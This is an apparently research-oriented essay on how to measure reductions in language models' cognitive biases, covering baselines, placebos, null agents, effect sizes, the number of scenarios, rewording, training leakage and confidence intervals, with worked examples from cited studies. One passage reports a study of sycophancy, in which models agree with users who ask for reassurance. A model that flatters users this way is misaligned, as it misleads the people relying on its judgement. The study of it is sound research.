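The models rank in the same order by both standards, but the gap between Claude and Llama is 33 points by one and 12 by the other. Most of the difference comes from two questions. One tests probability weighting (usually, treating small chances as larger than they are), and the other tests narrow framing (judging decisions one at a time when they should be judged together). Claude's answers to these questions were never rational or human-like, so it was 100% biased by the rational standard and 0% biased by the human one. If an intervention made all of these answers rational, the relative reduction in bias would be 100% by the rational standard and undefined by the human one.

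The standard also changes the measured effect of an intervention. Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of the mistakes people make with risky choices and told them to avoid these mistakes. On the three questions tested, rational answers instead became about 29 percentage points less common. Human-like answers became about 20 points more common, and answers that were neither rational nor human-like made up the remaining 9 points.

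The appropriate standard depends on the use. An investor who relies on a model's advice loses money from irrational choices whether or not people typically make them. A researcher who uses models in place of human participants wants human-like answers, so the same change would be an improvement for that purpose.

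## What should the reduction be compared with?

After deciding what counts as biased, researchers have to choose a baseline, and there are at least five candidates. Suppose a model has a bias score of 0.30 after an intervention. The table compares that score with an invented score for each baseline.

| Baseline | Its score | The treated model | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, untreated | 0.40 | 25% lower | Did the score fall after the intervention? |
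| Same model with a placebo | 0.36 | 17% lower | Did the active content make it fall? |
| Null agent | 0.10 | Excess over the null agent fell by 33% | How much of the real bias went away? |
| Different model, untreated | 0.50 | 40% lower | Which of the two models is less biased? |
| People | 0.25 | 20% higher | Is the model more biased than the people it might replace? |

A placebo condition copies an intervention's form, such as its length or an extra turn in the conversation, without its active content. The null agent has no bias but still scores 0.10, so only the model's excess over that score counts as bias. That excess fell from 0.30 to 0.20. Each comparison is useful for a different question, but a researcher can easily choose the wrong one, for example by crediting a warning with an effect that any extra text would have had.

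### A neutral message can change the score

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured how much a bias score depends on what the user wrote before the question. They took scenarios for nine biases from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues: anchoring, availability, bandwagon, confirmation, framing, in-group favouritism, loss aversion, status quo bias and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a project will take). Eight models from 2024 answered the control and treatment versions of each scenario in three conditions:

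- no turn, where the model saw only the scenario
- a neutral turn, where an unbiased message from the user came first
- a biased turn, where the user's message expressed one of the nine biases.

A language model wrote the messages, and three others checked that each biased message sounded natural and had a recognisable bias. The study combines each of nine biases in the scenarios with each of nine in the messages, with 300 messages per combination, for a total of 24,300 sets of prompts. The scores below are average absolute values, and the percentages are recalculated from the published differences.

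| Model | No turn | Neutral turn | Biased turn | Neutral vs none | Biased vs none | Biased vs neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 | +25% | +15% | −8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 | +14% | +5% | −8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 | −26% | −16% | +13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 | +5% | 0% | −5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 | +6% | +8% | +2% |
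| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 | +13% | +11% | −2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 | +12% | +8% | −4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 | +17% | +9% | −7% |

The neutral message raised the score of seven models and cut Claude's by about 26%, although nothing in it was meant to reduce bias. If researchers had replaced it with a warning about bias and compared the result with the ordinary prompt, they could have reported a 26% reduction in Claude even if the warning did nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, a warning would have had to offset a 25% increase before it showed any benefit.

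The choice of baseline can even determine whether an effect looks good or bad. Biased messages raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15% compared with no message, but lowered it by 8% compared with a neutral one. They lowered Claude's score compared with no message and raised it compared with a neutral one. The two comparisons gave effects in opposite directions for six of the eight models, though the 2% fall for Qwen could easily be due to chance.

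Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message makes most models more careful, because their training has taught them to resist such statements. The exception was the planning fallacy, which biased messages increased in all eight models, perhaps because people express optimism indirectly, by giving a short deadline. However, users did not pass on their particular bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change from a neutral to a biased message was about the same whether the message expressed the bias under test (−0.020) or another one (−0.026).

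The exact size of these effects is uncertain, partly because the paper describes the scoring in two ways. In the main text, models give numerical answers that are scored with Malberg and colleagues' ratio, while in the appendices they choose A, B or C and score 0, 0.5 or 1. The averages also ignore sign, so a message that only made a model more erratic would raise its score. Each scenario had just one neutral message, and the model replied to it before seeing the question, so its own reply could account for some of the change.

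### Why another model is a poor baseline

With no preceding message, Phi-4 scored 0.437 and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.342. Switching from Phi-4 to Gemma would therefore lower the measured bias by 22% without any intervention. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but it is misleading as a measure of a treatment's effect. If extra training lowered Phi-4's score by 10%, to 0.393, Phi-4 would still look 15% more biased than untreated Gemma. If the same training had no effect on Gemma, comparing Gemma with untreated Phi-4 would still show a 22% reduction.

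Such a comparison adds two differences together:

treated A − untreated B = (treated A − untreated A) + (untreated A − untreated B)

Only the first bracket is the effect of the intervention. The second contains every other difference between the models, including their size, training data, safety training and response to the wording of the test. Du's comparison of a trained LLaMA 2 model with GPT-4 includes both, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

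It also makes differences between models hard to explain. Weerasekara and colleagues attribute Claude's unusual results to Constitutional AI, a method in which Anthropic trains models on feedback based on written principles. They may be right, but Claude is the only one of the eight models that they describe as trained this way, and it differs from the others in many other ways. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, only one of which had received that training.

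### Placebos for instructions, training and steering

For an added instruction, a good placebo has the same length, position and tone but concerns something unrelated to the bias. For example, a warning about arbitrary numbers could be compared with an equally long reminder about spelling. A general request to think carefully is less suitable as a placebo because it might reduce the bias too. Comparing the warning with that request would instead show whether a specific warning works better than a general one.

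Huang and colleagues found that the form of a prompt matters when they trained a simple classifier to detect bias triggers from a model's activations. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, even at the earliest layer, where the model has barely begun to process meaning. The prompts without a trigger also contained an extra instruction to think carefully, and the researchers concluded that the classifier was detecting this instruction instead of the bias. They then added guidance of equal length to both versions of the prompt, encouraging the bias in one (options listed first "may deserve closer consideration") and discouraging it in the other.

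This design removes the difference in length, but an instruction that encourages a bias can raise the score, so it isn't a placebo. If a model scored 20 with neither instruction, 25 with the one that encourages the bias and 18 with the one that discourages it, the scores under the two instructions would differ by 7 points, but the bias would have fallen only 2 points from its ordinary level.

Even an irrelevant addition can affect a model's decisions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels shifted most models' verdicts on pairs of answers that came from the same source. Testing several placebos with different wording would show how much the result depends on the one chosen.

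The equivalent of a placebo for a training method is training on the same data for the same length of time without the component being tested. Damani and colleagues made this comparison. Their calibration method cut OLMo-2-7B's error on familiar questions by 89% from its level before training, but ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions achieved more than half of that reduction. Compared with ordinary training, their method cut the error by 76%, which is a much better estimate of what the calibration reward contributed.

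The placebo for steering is a random edit of the same size to the model's activations, since any large enough edit might disturb its answers. Huang and colleagues included this control in the steering experiment that reduced bias by 26–32%. Random edits also reduced bias, as did edits at right angles to the learned direction, which contain none of it. The learned directions did only 1.6% better. Whether that figure is in percentage points or relative terms, most of the reduction seems to have come from disturbing the activations, regardless of direction.

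Another of their results fits this explanation. Directions learned from one family of biases lowered the score for other families by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.14 for their own family. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions capture something general about bias. A general disturbance to the model would produce a similar result, and the edit against judgement biases lowered Qwen2.5-72B's results on 25 other tests by an average of 19.0 points. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than one point on those tests, though, so the edits did not simply impair both models.

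### What would an unbiased agent score?

The betting examples showed that a gambler who ignores losses can still get a positive loss-chasing score. Participants without a bias can also appear biased in tests that seem to have an obvious neutral point. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave 39 statements about animals from two groups to nine models and about 100 people. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, which is the same ratio. Participants then chose a teammate from one of the groups.

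Mai and colleagues set the neutral point at 50%, since neither group has the better record. Against that point, the models look heavily biased towards the larger group, because they chose the smaller one only 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for people. But a null agent that starts with no opinion, treating every possible share of good deeds as equally likely, would get the maximum bias score. By a standard rule of probability, its estimate of that share after reading the statements is (good + 1) / (total + 2), which gives 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller. It would therefore choose the larger group every time.

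In a further test, the larger group had 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, which was a slightly worse record than the smaller group's. The same null agent would prefer the smaller group here, but the four models tested, including GPT-5.2, chose it only 22% to 35% of the time. So there does seem to be a bias, but how far the models' choices were from 50% in the original task is a poor measure of its size.

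Researchers can also measure the neutral point instead of assuming it is 50%. When both groups had 13 statements and equally good records, GPT-4o chose the originally smaller group 37% of the time, so something other than the number of statements was already lowering its rate of choosing that group. In the main task it chose the smaller group 5% of the time, which is 45 percentage points below the assumed neutral point but only 32 below the measured one.

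A percentage reduction depends just as much on where zero is set. In another task, participants rated how likely two events were to be connected, from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". When Mai and colleagues edited the activations of a small Llama 3 model, its average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48. They report reductions of up to 24.6%, which is this fall divided by 5.94. But the scale has no zero, and by their own standard an unbiased answer is 4. The excess over 4 fell from 1.94 to 0.48, a reduction of 75%.

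### Effect sizes for models and people

Comparing models with people brings in another difficulty, because psychologists usually report standardised effect sizes. The most common for averages is Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average answers in two conditions, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

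Suppose an anchor moves the average answer by 4 points for both people and a model. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, then d = 4/20 = 0.2. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 2, then d = 4/2 = 2. The model's effect looks ten times as large only because its answers vary less.

Models' answers often vary less than people's. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had three models set minimum prices in a simulated auction, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the models' prices with those people had set in earlier experiments. The standard deviation was 23.3 for people, 11.7 for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had given each simulated seller a real person's age, gender and field of study, and changing the temperature made little difference. With these standard deviations,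 a 4-point shift would be d = 0.17 in people and 0.53 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An intervention can also change d without changing the bias. If the shift stays at 4 points while the standard deviation doubles from 2 to 4, d falls from 2 to 1. Someone could then report a 50% reduction in the effect size even though the model's answers only became more variable.

At the other extreme, if a model answers 50 every time without the anchor and 54 every time with it, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They repeated 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had rerun psychology experiments with people, and collected 1,000 responses from each of four models in every setting. Some responses varied so little that the researchers could not calculate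 an effect.

Other effects could be calculated but were implausibly large. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, twelve effect sizes were larger than 4 and one reached 21.6, whereas none in the human project exceeded 2. Raising the temperature generally reduced the effects but also produced more nonsensical answers. At 1.5, only 5 of the 14 studies were still usable for two of the models.

For shares, such as the percentage of biased answers, the usual measure is Cohen's h:

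h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Cohen's h gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A 14-point fall from 50% to 36% gives an h of 0.28, but a 14-point fall from 15% to 1% gives an h of 0.60. Low temperatures can inflate h too, even though its formula has no standard deviation. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 49% chance of picking the biased option without the trigger and a 51% chance with it. Then h is about 0.04. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the more likely option, so the share of biased choices rises from 0% to 100% and h reaches its maximum of 3.14.

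### Do models exaggerate human effects?

Large comparisons tend to find bigger effects in models than in people. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 154 experiments published in five psychology and management journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the 417 main effects that were significant in people and had a clear direction.

GPT-4 was less successful at reproducing the size of the effects. Cui and colleagues converted the effects to correlations, which run from 0 for no effect to 1 for a perfect relationship. The average was 0.32 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for people. The human value was below GPT-4's 95% confidence interval for about half the effects and above it for 29%, so GPT-4 overstated some effects and understated others. It also produced a significant result in 71.6% of the cases where the human study had found none. According to *This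 human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), that figure reached 83% for one model in a later version with 156 experiments. The same review cites Hewitt and colleagues, who also found that models overestimated human effects in 70 survey experiments.

A correlation depends on the spread of the answers, just as d does, so more uniform answers could explain part of the gap. Cui and colleagues support this explanation by noting that 97% of GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones. But they also collected 1.5 times as many answers as the original studies, which alone makes an interval about 18% narrower and a significant result more likely.

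Models can differ widely even in a single experiment. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) analysed 522 people's accuracy ratings of news headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label and some without. They then gave three models the same headlines with short descriptions of the participants. After allowing for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

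When people and models answer the same question on the same scale, it is simplest to compare their shifts directly and also report the standard deviations. In the rating task of Mai and colleagues, people averaged 4.34 and GPT-4o averaged 5.89, so GPT-4o's shift from the neutral rating of 4 was 5.6 times as large. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.95 for people and 0.3 for GPT-4o. Dividing each shift by its own standard deviation gives about 0.36 and 6, which makes GPT-4o look nearly 18 times as biased. Dividing both by the human standard deviation gives 0.36 and 2.0, which keeps the ratio at 5.6.

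### The case for human baselines

Despite these difficulties, a company considering a model for a job that people now do needs to know how the two compare. After a 50% reduction, the model may still be more biased than the company's staff, or it may have been less biased than them from the start. The comparison can also vary by task. GPT-5.2 was further from neutral than people in two of Mai and colleagues' three tasks, but in the third, a choice between two companies' shares, it chose the smaller company 43% of the time and people chose it 40% of the time.

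Human answers also help when nobody knows the right answer. In one of the two rating scenarios, emails between your boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before you are refused a promotion. Mai and colleagues treat "uncertain" as the unbiased answer, but someone could reasonably suspect a connection. Whatever the right ratings are, GPT-5.2 rated the connections as much stronger than people did, averaging 6.24 over both scenarios compared with 4.34 for people.

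The people also have to be tested properly, because those who choose at random can look less biased than a model that read everything. Their 46% in the animal task is close to what random choice would give, and some of them may have skimmed the 39 statements. An attention check removes only the most careless participants.

Human biases also change with the circumstances. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,648 people made decisions in a chat with a bot. Some first answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music, while others had to compare several musicians' fees, ratings and numbers of shows from memory. The harder conversation strengthened framing and status quo effects in some of the decisions. Human bias measured in a short survey may therefore be too low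 a baseline for a model that gets the same question in the middle of a long conversation.

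## How many scenarios are needed, and how different must they be?

Kraishan's instruction to restate every number lowered anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but the result was not statistically significant. The average reduction was nine times as large in one scenario (0.036) as in another (0.004). Seven models answered each scenario many times, but we can't tell from those answers what would happen in a sixth scenario. Even perfect agreement among five scenarios is fairly weak evidence, because if the instruction did nothing, all five would still move in the same direction 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

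Researchers can add variety to a test in four ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What varies | Example | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One budget question, sent 200 times | The model's answers to that exact prompt |
| Wording | The same budget question, phrased ten ways | The model's answers to that budget question |
| Scenarios | Budgets, prices and deadlines at many companies | Management decisions of this kind |
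| Domains and settings | Medical or legal decisions, or a budget question inside a longer task | The range of uses the researchers sampled |

Most published percentages are about the third or fourth row, because a result for one invented telecommunications company is of little interest. But the large numbers in the same papers often come from the first row.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

In psychology, the fixed-effect fallacy is the mistake of treating a few test items as if they were the whole population of items. Herbert Clark described it in 1973 in research on language, where experimenters tested a handful of words on many people and then drew conclusions about words in general.

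*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The data are the same, but the second title requires evidence that other nouns and verbs would give the same result.

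Testing more people doesn't provide that evidence. *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination* (Mitterer, 2022) criticised an experiment in which more than 250,000 people received emails from senders with typically Black or typically white names. People replied less often when the name was typically Black. But the experiment used only ten names, and people may react to a name for reasons other than race, such as how old-fashioned it sounds.

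More people can make the problem worse. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate differences between stimuli and compared the usual analysis with the correct one, which allows for those differences. The correct analysis gave a standardised effect that was on average 17% smaller with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and 67% smaller with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports that in extreme cases the usual tests detect a nonexistent effect at least ten times as often as they should. The standard remedy now is a mixed model, which estimates the variation between people and the variation between stimuli together. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) recommend it in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*.

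Tests of language models use repeated runs instead of human participants. One threat to validity listed in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, is treating many outputs from one model as independent participants. Bini and colleagues treated their runs this way.

### What extra runs can buy

Suppose researchers measure how much a warning lowers a bias score. They use S scenarios with k runs of each, where a run here means a matched pair of answers, one with the warning and one without. The variance of the average reduction is

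τ²/S + σ²/(Sk)

- τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true reduction between scenarios. It is large if the warning works well in some scenarios and badly in others.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of single runs around the true reduction in their own scenario.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured average typically is from the true average over all scenarios of this kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a test score in the same way, into "data variance" from the choice of questions and "prediction variance" from the randomness of the answers.

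Extra runs shrink only the second term. The table divides 1,000 runs in different ways, with τ = 0.20 and σ = 0.5.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.017 |

Suppose the bias score was 0.40 and the warning lowered it by 0.10, a relative reduction of 25%. If we treat the 0.40 as exact and take about two standard errors on either side, 100 scenarios give a range from a 12.5% to a 37.5% reduction. Five scenarios give a range from a 20% increase to a 70% reduction. Running each of the five a million times would hardly help, because the standard error with five scenarios can't fall below 0.089.

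Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.017, no matter how few scenarios there are. With five scenarios, the true standard error is more than five times as large.

The average also doesn't show how the warning performs in individual scenarios. If the true reductions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the warning increases the bias in about 31% of scenarios. Testing more scenarios would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't change that share.

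Measurements on other tasks suggest that repeated runs often add even less information than in this example. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. For the most repetitive model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found similarly strong correlations between runs on programming problems, from 0.59 to 0.95, compared with the 0.14 implied by the example above. However, both studies measured single answers. The correlation may be lower for a reduction, since subtracting one answer from another removes any effect the scenario has on both.

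If scenarios cost nothing, the best design would be one run of each. In practice somebody has to write and check them, so it can make sense to run each one several times. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is

k = (σ/τ) × √(cost of a scenario / cost of a run)

With the values above and a scenario that costs 100 times as much as a run, this gives 25 runs. But researchers rarely know τ in advance. They can estimate it from a pilot study, though a pilot with five scenarios will give only a rough idea.

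### Does the result survive rewording?

The effect of rewording a prompt should be compared with the variation between identical prompts. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 statements containing social stereotypes. It did not test decision-making biases, but the same measurement problem arises with them. The models changed their answer on 10.5% of statements across three equivalent wordings, and on 6.3% across three identical prompts at a temperature of zero. So more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording occurred without any rewording. The difference of about 4 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5.

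Small changes to individual answers can still add up to a large change in the score. Across five wordings of the question, the share of stereotyped answers varied by 5 percentage points for the most stable model and by 14 for LLaMA-3 70B. If researchers reworded the question while adding their intervention, they could mistake a change of this size for a reduction in bias. The ranking of the models was more stable, with nearly the same order under four of the five wordings.

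Decision-making biases seem to depend on wording as well. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) describes Pagliaro's study of eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, the choice of wording contributed more uncertainty than the randomness of the answers did. Many effects that looked significant when Pagliaro used individual answers as the unit of analysis no longer did when the unit was the wording.

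The measured reduction also depends on how the intervention is worded, and adding scenarios doesn't reduce this source of error. A single warning about anchoring is one sample from all the warnings the researchers could have written. If the reduction varies between wordings with a standard deviation of ω, testing W wordings adds ω²/W to the variance of the estimate. With ω = 0.05 and one wording, the standard error for 100 scenarios rises from 0.025 to 0.056.

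Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They added to the prompt a line that asked for reassurance, expressed distress or told the model to judge independently, then tried two paraphrases of each line. The table shows the change in the rate of sycophantic answers on two sets of questions.

| Questions | Added line | Original wording | Average of two paraphrases |
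|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful statements | Asks for reassurance | +0.224 | +0.198 |
| | Expresses distress | −0.008 | +0.014 |
| | Asks for independent judgement | −0.196 | −0.182 |
| Moral disputes | Asks for reassurance | +0.153 | +0.142 |
| | Expresses distress | +0.052 | +0.061 |
| | Asks for independent judgement | −0.042 | −0.029 |

One effect changed sign, but it was so close to zero that chance could easily explain the change. The other five kept their direction, but their sizes were less stable. After rewording, the request for independent judgement worked 7% less well on the doubtful statements and 31% less well on the moral disputes. Rewording can therefore change a percentage reduction considerably without changing the conclusion that the intervention helps.

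Framing effects have persisted in a stricter test. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. One version of each prompt gave the chance of success and the other gave the matching chance of failure. The models' recommendations differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases (95% interval 30.5% to 34.4%), mostly switching between "uncertain" and a definite answer. The researchers then rewrote a sample of the scenarios as ordinary conversation and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Recommendations still differed far more often between the two framings than between repeated runs of the same framing. When the researchers put the probabilities into a standard form, the rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, a relative reduction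 of 80%.

How much wording matters depends on what is being scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ten prompts, with 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variation in how many there were. Repeated runs explained 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in number. Some of the prompts were whole strategies, such as asking the model to play a creative person, so the 36% and 4% don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. Every prompt asked for uses of a plastic bottle, so the study covered only one scenario.

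### The surrounding task

A model in use usually makes decisions as part of a larger task, such as writing a report. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task affects the decision. Five models compared pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. They answered either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

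Changing the context produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of the comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, while paraphrasing did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. Since about 5% of such tests come out significant by chance, temperature may have had no effect. The results suggest that a bias test result that holds up under paraphrasing could still change when the question appears in a real document. However, these percentages count significant differences without measuring their size, so they don't show that context matters nearly four times as much as wording.

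All five models favoured richer countries more with no context than they did on average across the five conditions. A bias score from a bare question may likewise be unusually high or low, rather than near the midpoint between contexts.

The models still ranked 50 outcomes, from receiving money to nuclear war, similarly in different contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The exact trade-offs were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between the values a model placed on them differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. Broad comparisons, such as which of two biases is stronger, may therefore carry over to new settings more reliably than an exact figure like 24.3%.

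Gan and colleagues measured how much a wider range of prompts helps when the number of answers is fixed. They treated the average over 360 prompt templates in 18 conditions as the true score and tried to estimate it from 200 answers per model. The conditions differed in the task, the role given to the model, the perspective and the tone.

| Conditions covered | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.63 points |
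| 4 | 6.28 points |
| 9 | 3.80 points |
| 18 | 1.85 points |

The design in the top row used all 200 statements but only one template, and varying the statements did not make up for asking in only one way. Spreading the 200 answers at random over all the templates and statements gave an error of 1.86 points, about as good as planning them by condition. However, the true score is only an average over the study's own conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how well 18 conditions would predict a nineteenth.

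Taking more samples within one design doesn't help at all with some choices, such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends trying several options and reporting how much the result changes.

### When 285 prompts are 34 scenarios

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of prompts, but many of them are nearly identical. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models protect people and animals that are in no danger. In one prompt, a dog is standing safely in shallow water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The test has 285 prompts, but 140 of them only replace one animal with another. The researchers count 34 independent families of scenarios and calculate their uncertainty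 intervals from those.

If all prompts within a family gave the same result, an interval calculated as if the 285 prompts were independent would be only about a third as wide as it should be. Intervals for the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues could also be too narrow, because its 1,000 tests of each bias share a single pair of templates.

How researchers choose scenarios matters as much as how many they use. For one experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues picked eight scenes where models had been especially likely to rescue the dog, or its equivalent. That is reasonable for studying why models do this, but the original rates on those scenes would be a misleading baseline for measuring a reduction. A model might, for instance, give a biased answer half the time in every scenario. If researchers run each scenario four times and keep only those with four biased answers, their baseline is 100%.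 On the next test the rate will be about 50%, which would look like a 50% reduction even without any intervention. To avoid this, they need to run the untreated model on the chosen scenarios again and use the new rate as the baseline.

### Famous experiments

Language models are trained on text that includes psychology textbooks, so a model may have learned about a classic experiment and its usual result. This is a form of training leakage, in which the training data includes test material or something close to it. Bose looked for the effects of leakage by running classic experiments in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either taken from the textbook version or newly invented.

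In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120b never followed the group. When it did, the model followed the group 83% of the time with the textbook lines and 39% with invented symbols. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case. But when Bose named the experiment and also told Llama 3.3 70B that it was warm and cooperative, the model conformed 46% of the time with the textbook lines and 4% with the invented symbols.

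These results matter for interventions because a warning such as "avoid anchoring bias" also names the experiment. The model may then give the answer it associates with doing well on that test, without becoming less biased in an unfamiliar decision. Bose's experiments don't show how common this is, because they named the experiment in the prompts and didn't test whether a model would recognise it unnamed.

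Replacing a famous scenario with invented content can also remove knowledge the model would use to answer. gpt-oss-120b showed no anchoring on questions about real quantities, but its estimates followed the anchor almost completely when the quantities were invented. This could be a bias that knowledge normally hides, but it could also be a reasonable response, because the number in the prompt is the only clue to the price of an imaginary commodity. A better replacement would change only the story and keep the facts a sensible person would use.

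### Keeping some scenarios back

Researchers can't measure how well an intervention works on the same scenarios they used to develop it. Suppose they try 20 useless wordings of a warning and keep the one with the best result. If each wording's error is independent, the standard errors calculated earlier imply that the chosen wording will appear to lower the bias by about 0.17 on average with five scenarios, and by about 0.05 with 100. This apparent effect will disappear when they test the wording on new scenarios.

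The usual remedy is to set some scenarios aside until the intervention is final. In their conversational test, Zhang, Cui and colleagues used eight scenarios for development and kept 32 for the results. A scenario has to be set aside with all its variants, because a scene with a cat is hardly a new test if the same scene with a dog was used in development.

Holding back entire domains is a more demanding test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* distinguishes "near generalization", where only details such as the number of rounds change, from much broader claims about human behaviour. It describes how the developers of Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, tested the model on both new participants and new experiments. Results can differ greatly between levels of generalization. For example, Damani and colleagues' calibration training helped much less on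 unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones.

Researchers can also draw the numbers in a task at random for each test, because the size of a bias often depends on them. In the study by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, describing the chance of failure instead of the chance of success raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Testing only the 20% chance would have shown an effect about five times as large as testing only the 80% chance.

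Lee and colleagues used a slot machine with fixed odds, so a model could learn to refuse that game. If the payout stayed the same but the chance of winning varied from 10% to 60%, some games would be worth playing, and the model would have to work out which. Randomising the numbers makes a memorised answer less likely to work, but only a different kind of decision can show whether the improvement extends beyond slot machines.

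## Which statistical checks does the figure need?

A percentage reduction comes from two measured scores, and both would change if researchers repeated the experiment. Readers therefore need a range as well as a single number, but papers rarely give one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

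Du's paper reports a 52.4% fall in loss-chasing but gives no range or sample sizes. The examples below use its scores, 0.187 for GPT-4 and 0.089 for the trained model, with hypothetical sample sizes. They treat each score as a share of decisions, one of two possible readings of Du's definition.

### An interval for a relative reduction

The relative reduction is 1 − R, where R = p₁/p₀ is the share after the intervention divided by the share before it, here 0.089/0.187 = 0.476. Halving and doubling are equally large changes in opposite directions, but a ratio of 0.5 is closer to 1 than a ratio of 2 is. Taking the natural logarithm puts them at equal distances from zero, since ln 0.5 is −0.69 and ln 2 is +0.69. It also turns the ratio into a difference, ln p₁ − ln p₀.

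A small error e in a share p changes ln p by about e/p. The standard error of ln p is therefore roughly the standard error of p divided by p, an approximation called the delta method. For n independent decisions, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p and combining the two arms gives

SE(ln R) = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀)]

With 100 independent decisions per arm, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.382. The logarithm of 0.476 is −0.742, so the 95% interval is −0.742 ± 1.96 × 0.382, or −1.491 to 0.006. Undoing the logarithm gives ratios from 0.225 to 1.006, so the interval for the 52% reduction runs from about −1% (a tiny increase) to 77%. With 1,000 independent decisions per arm, the interval narrows to between 40% and 62%.

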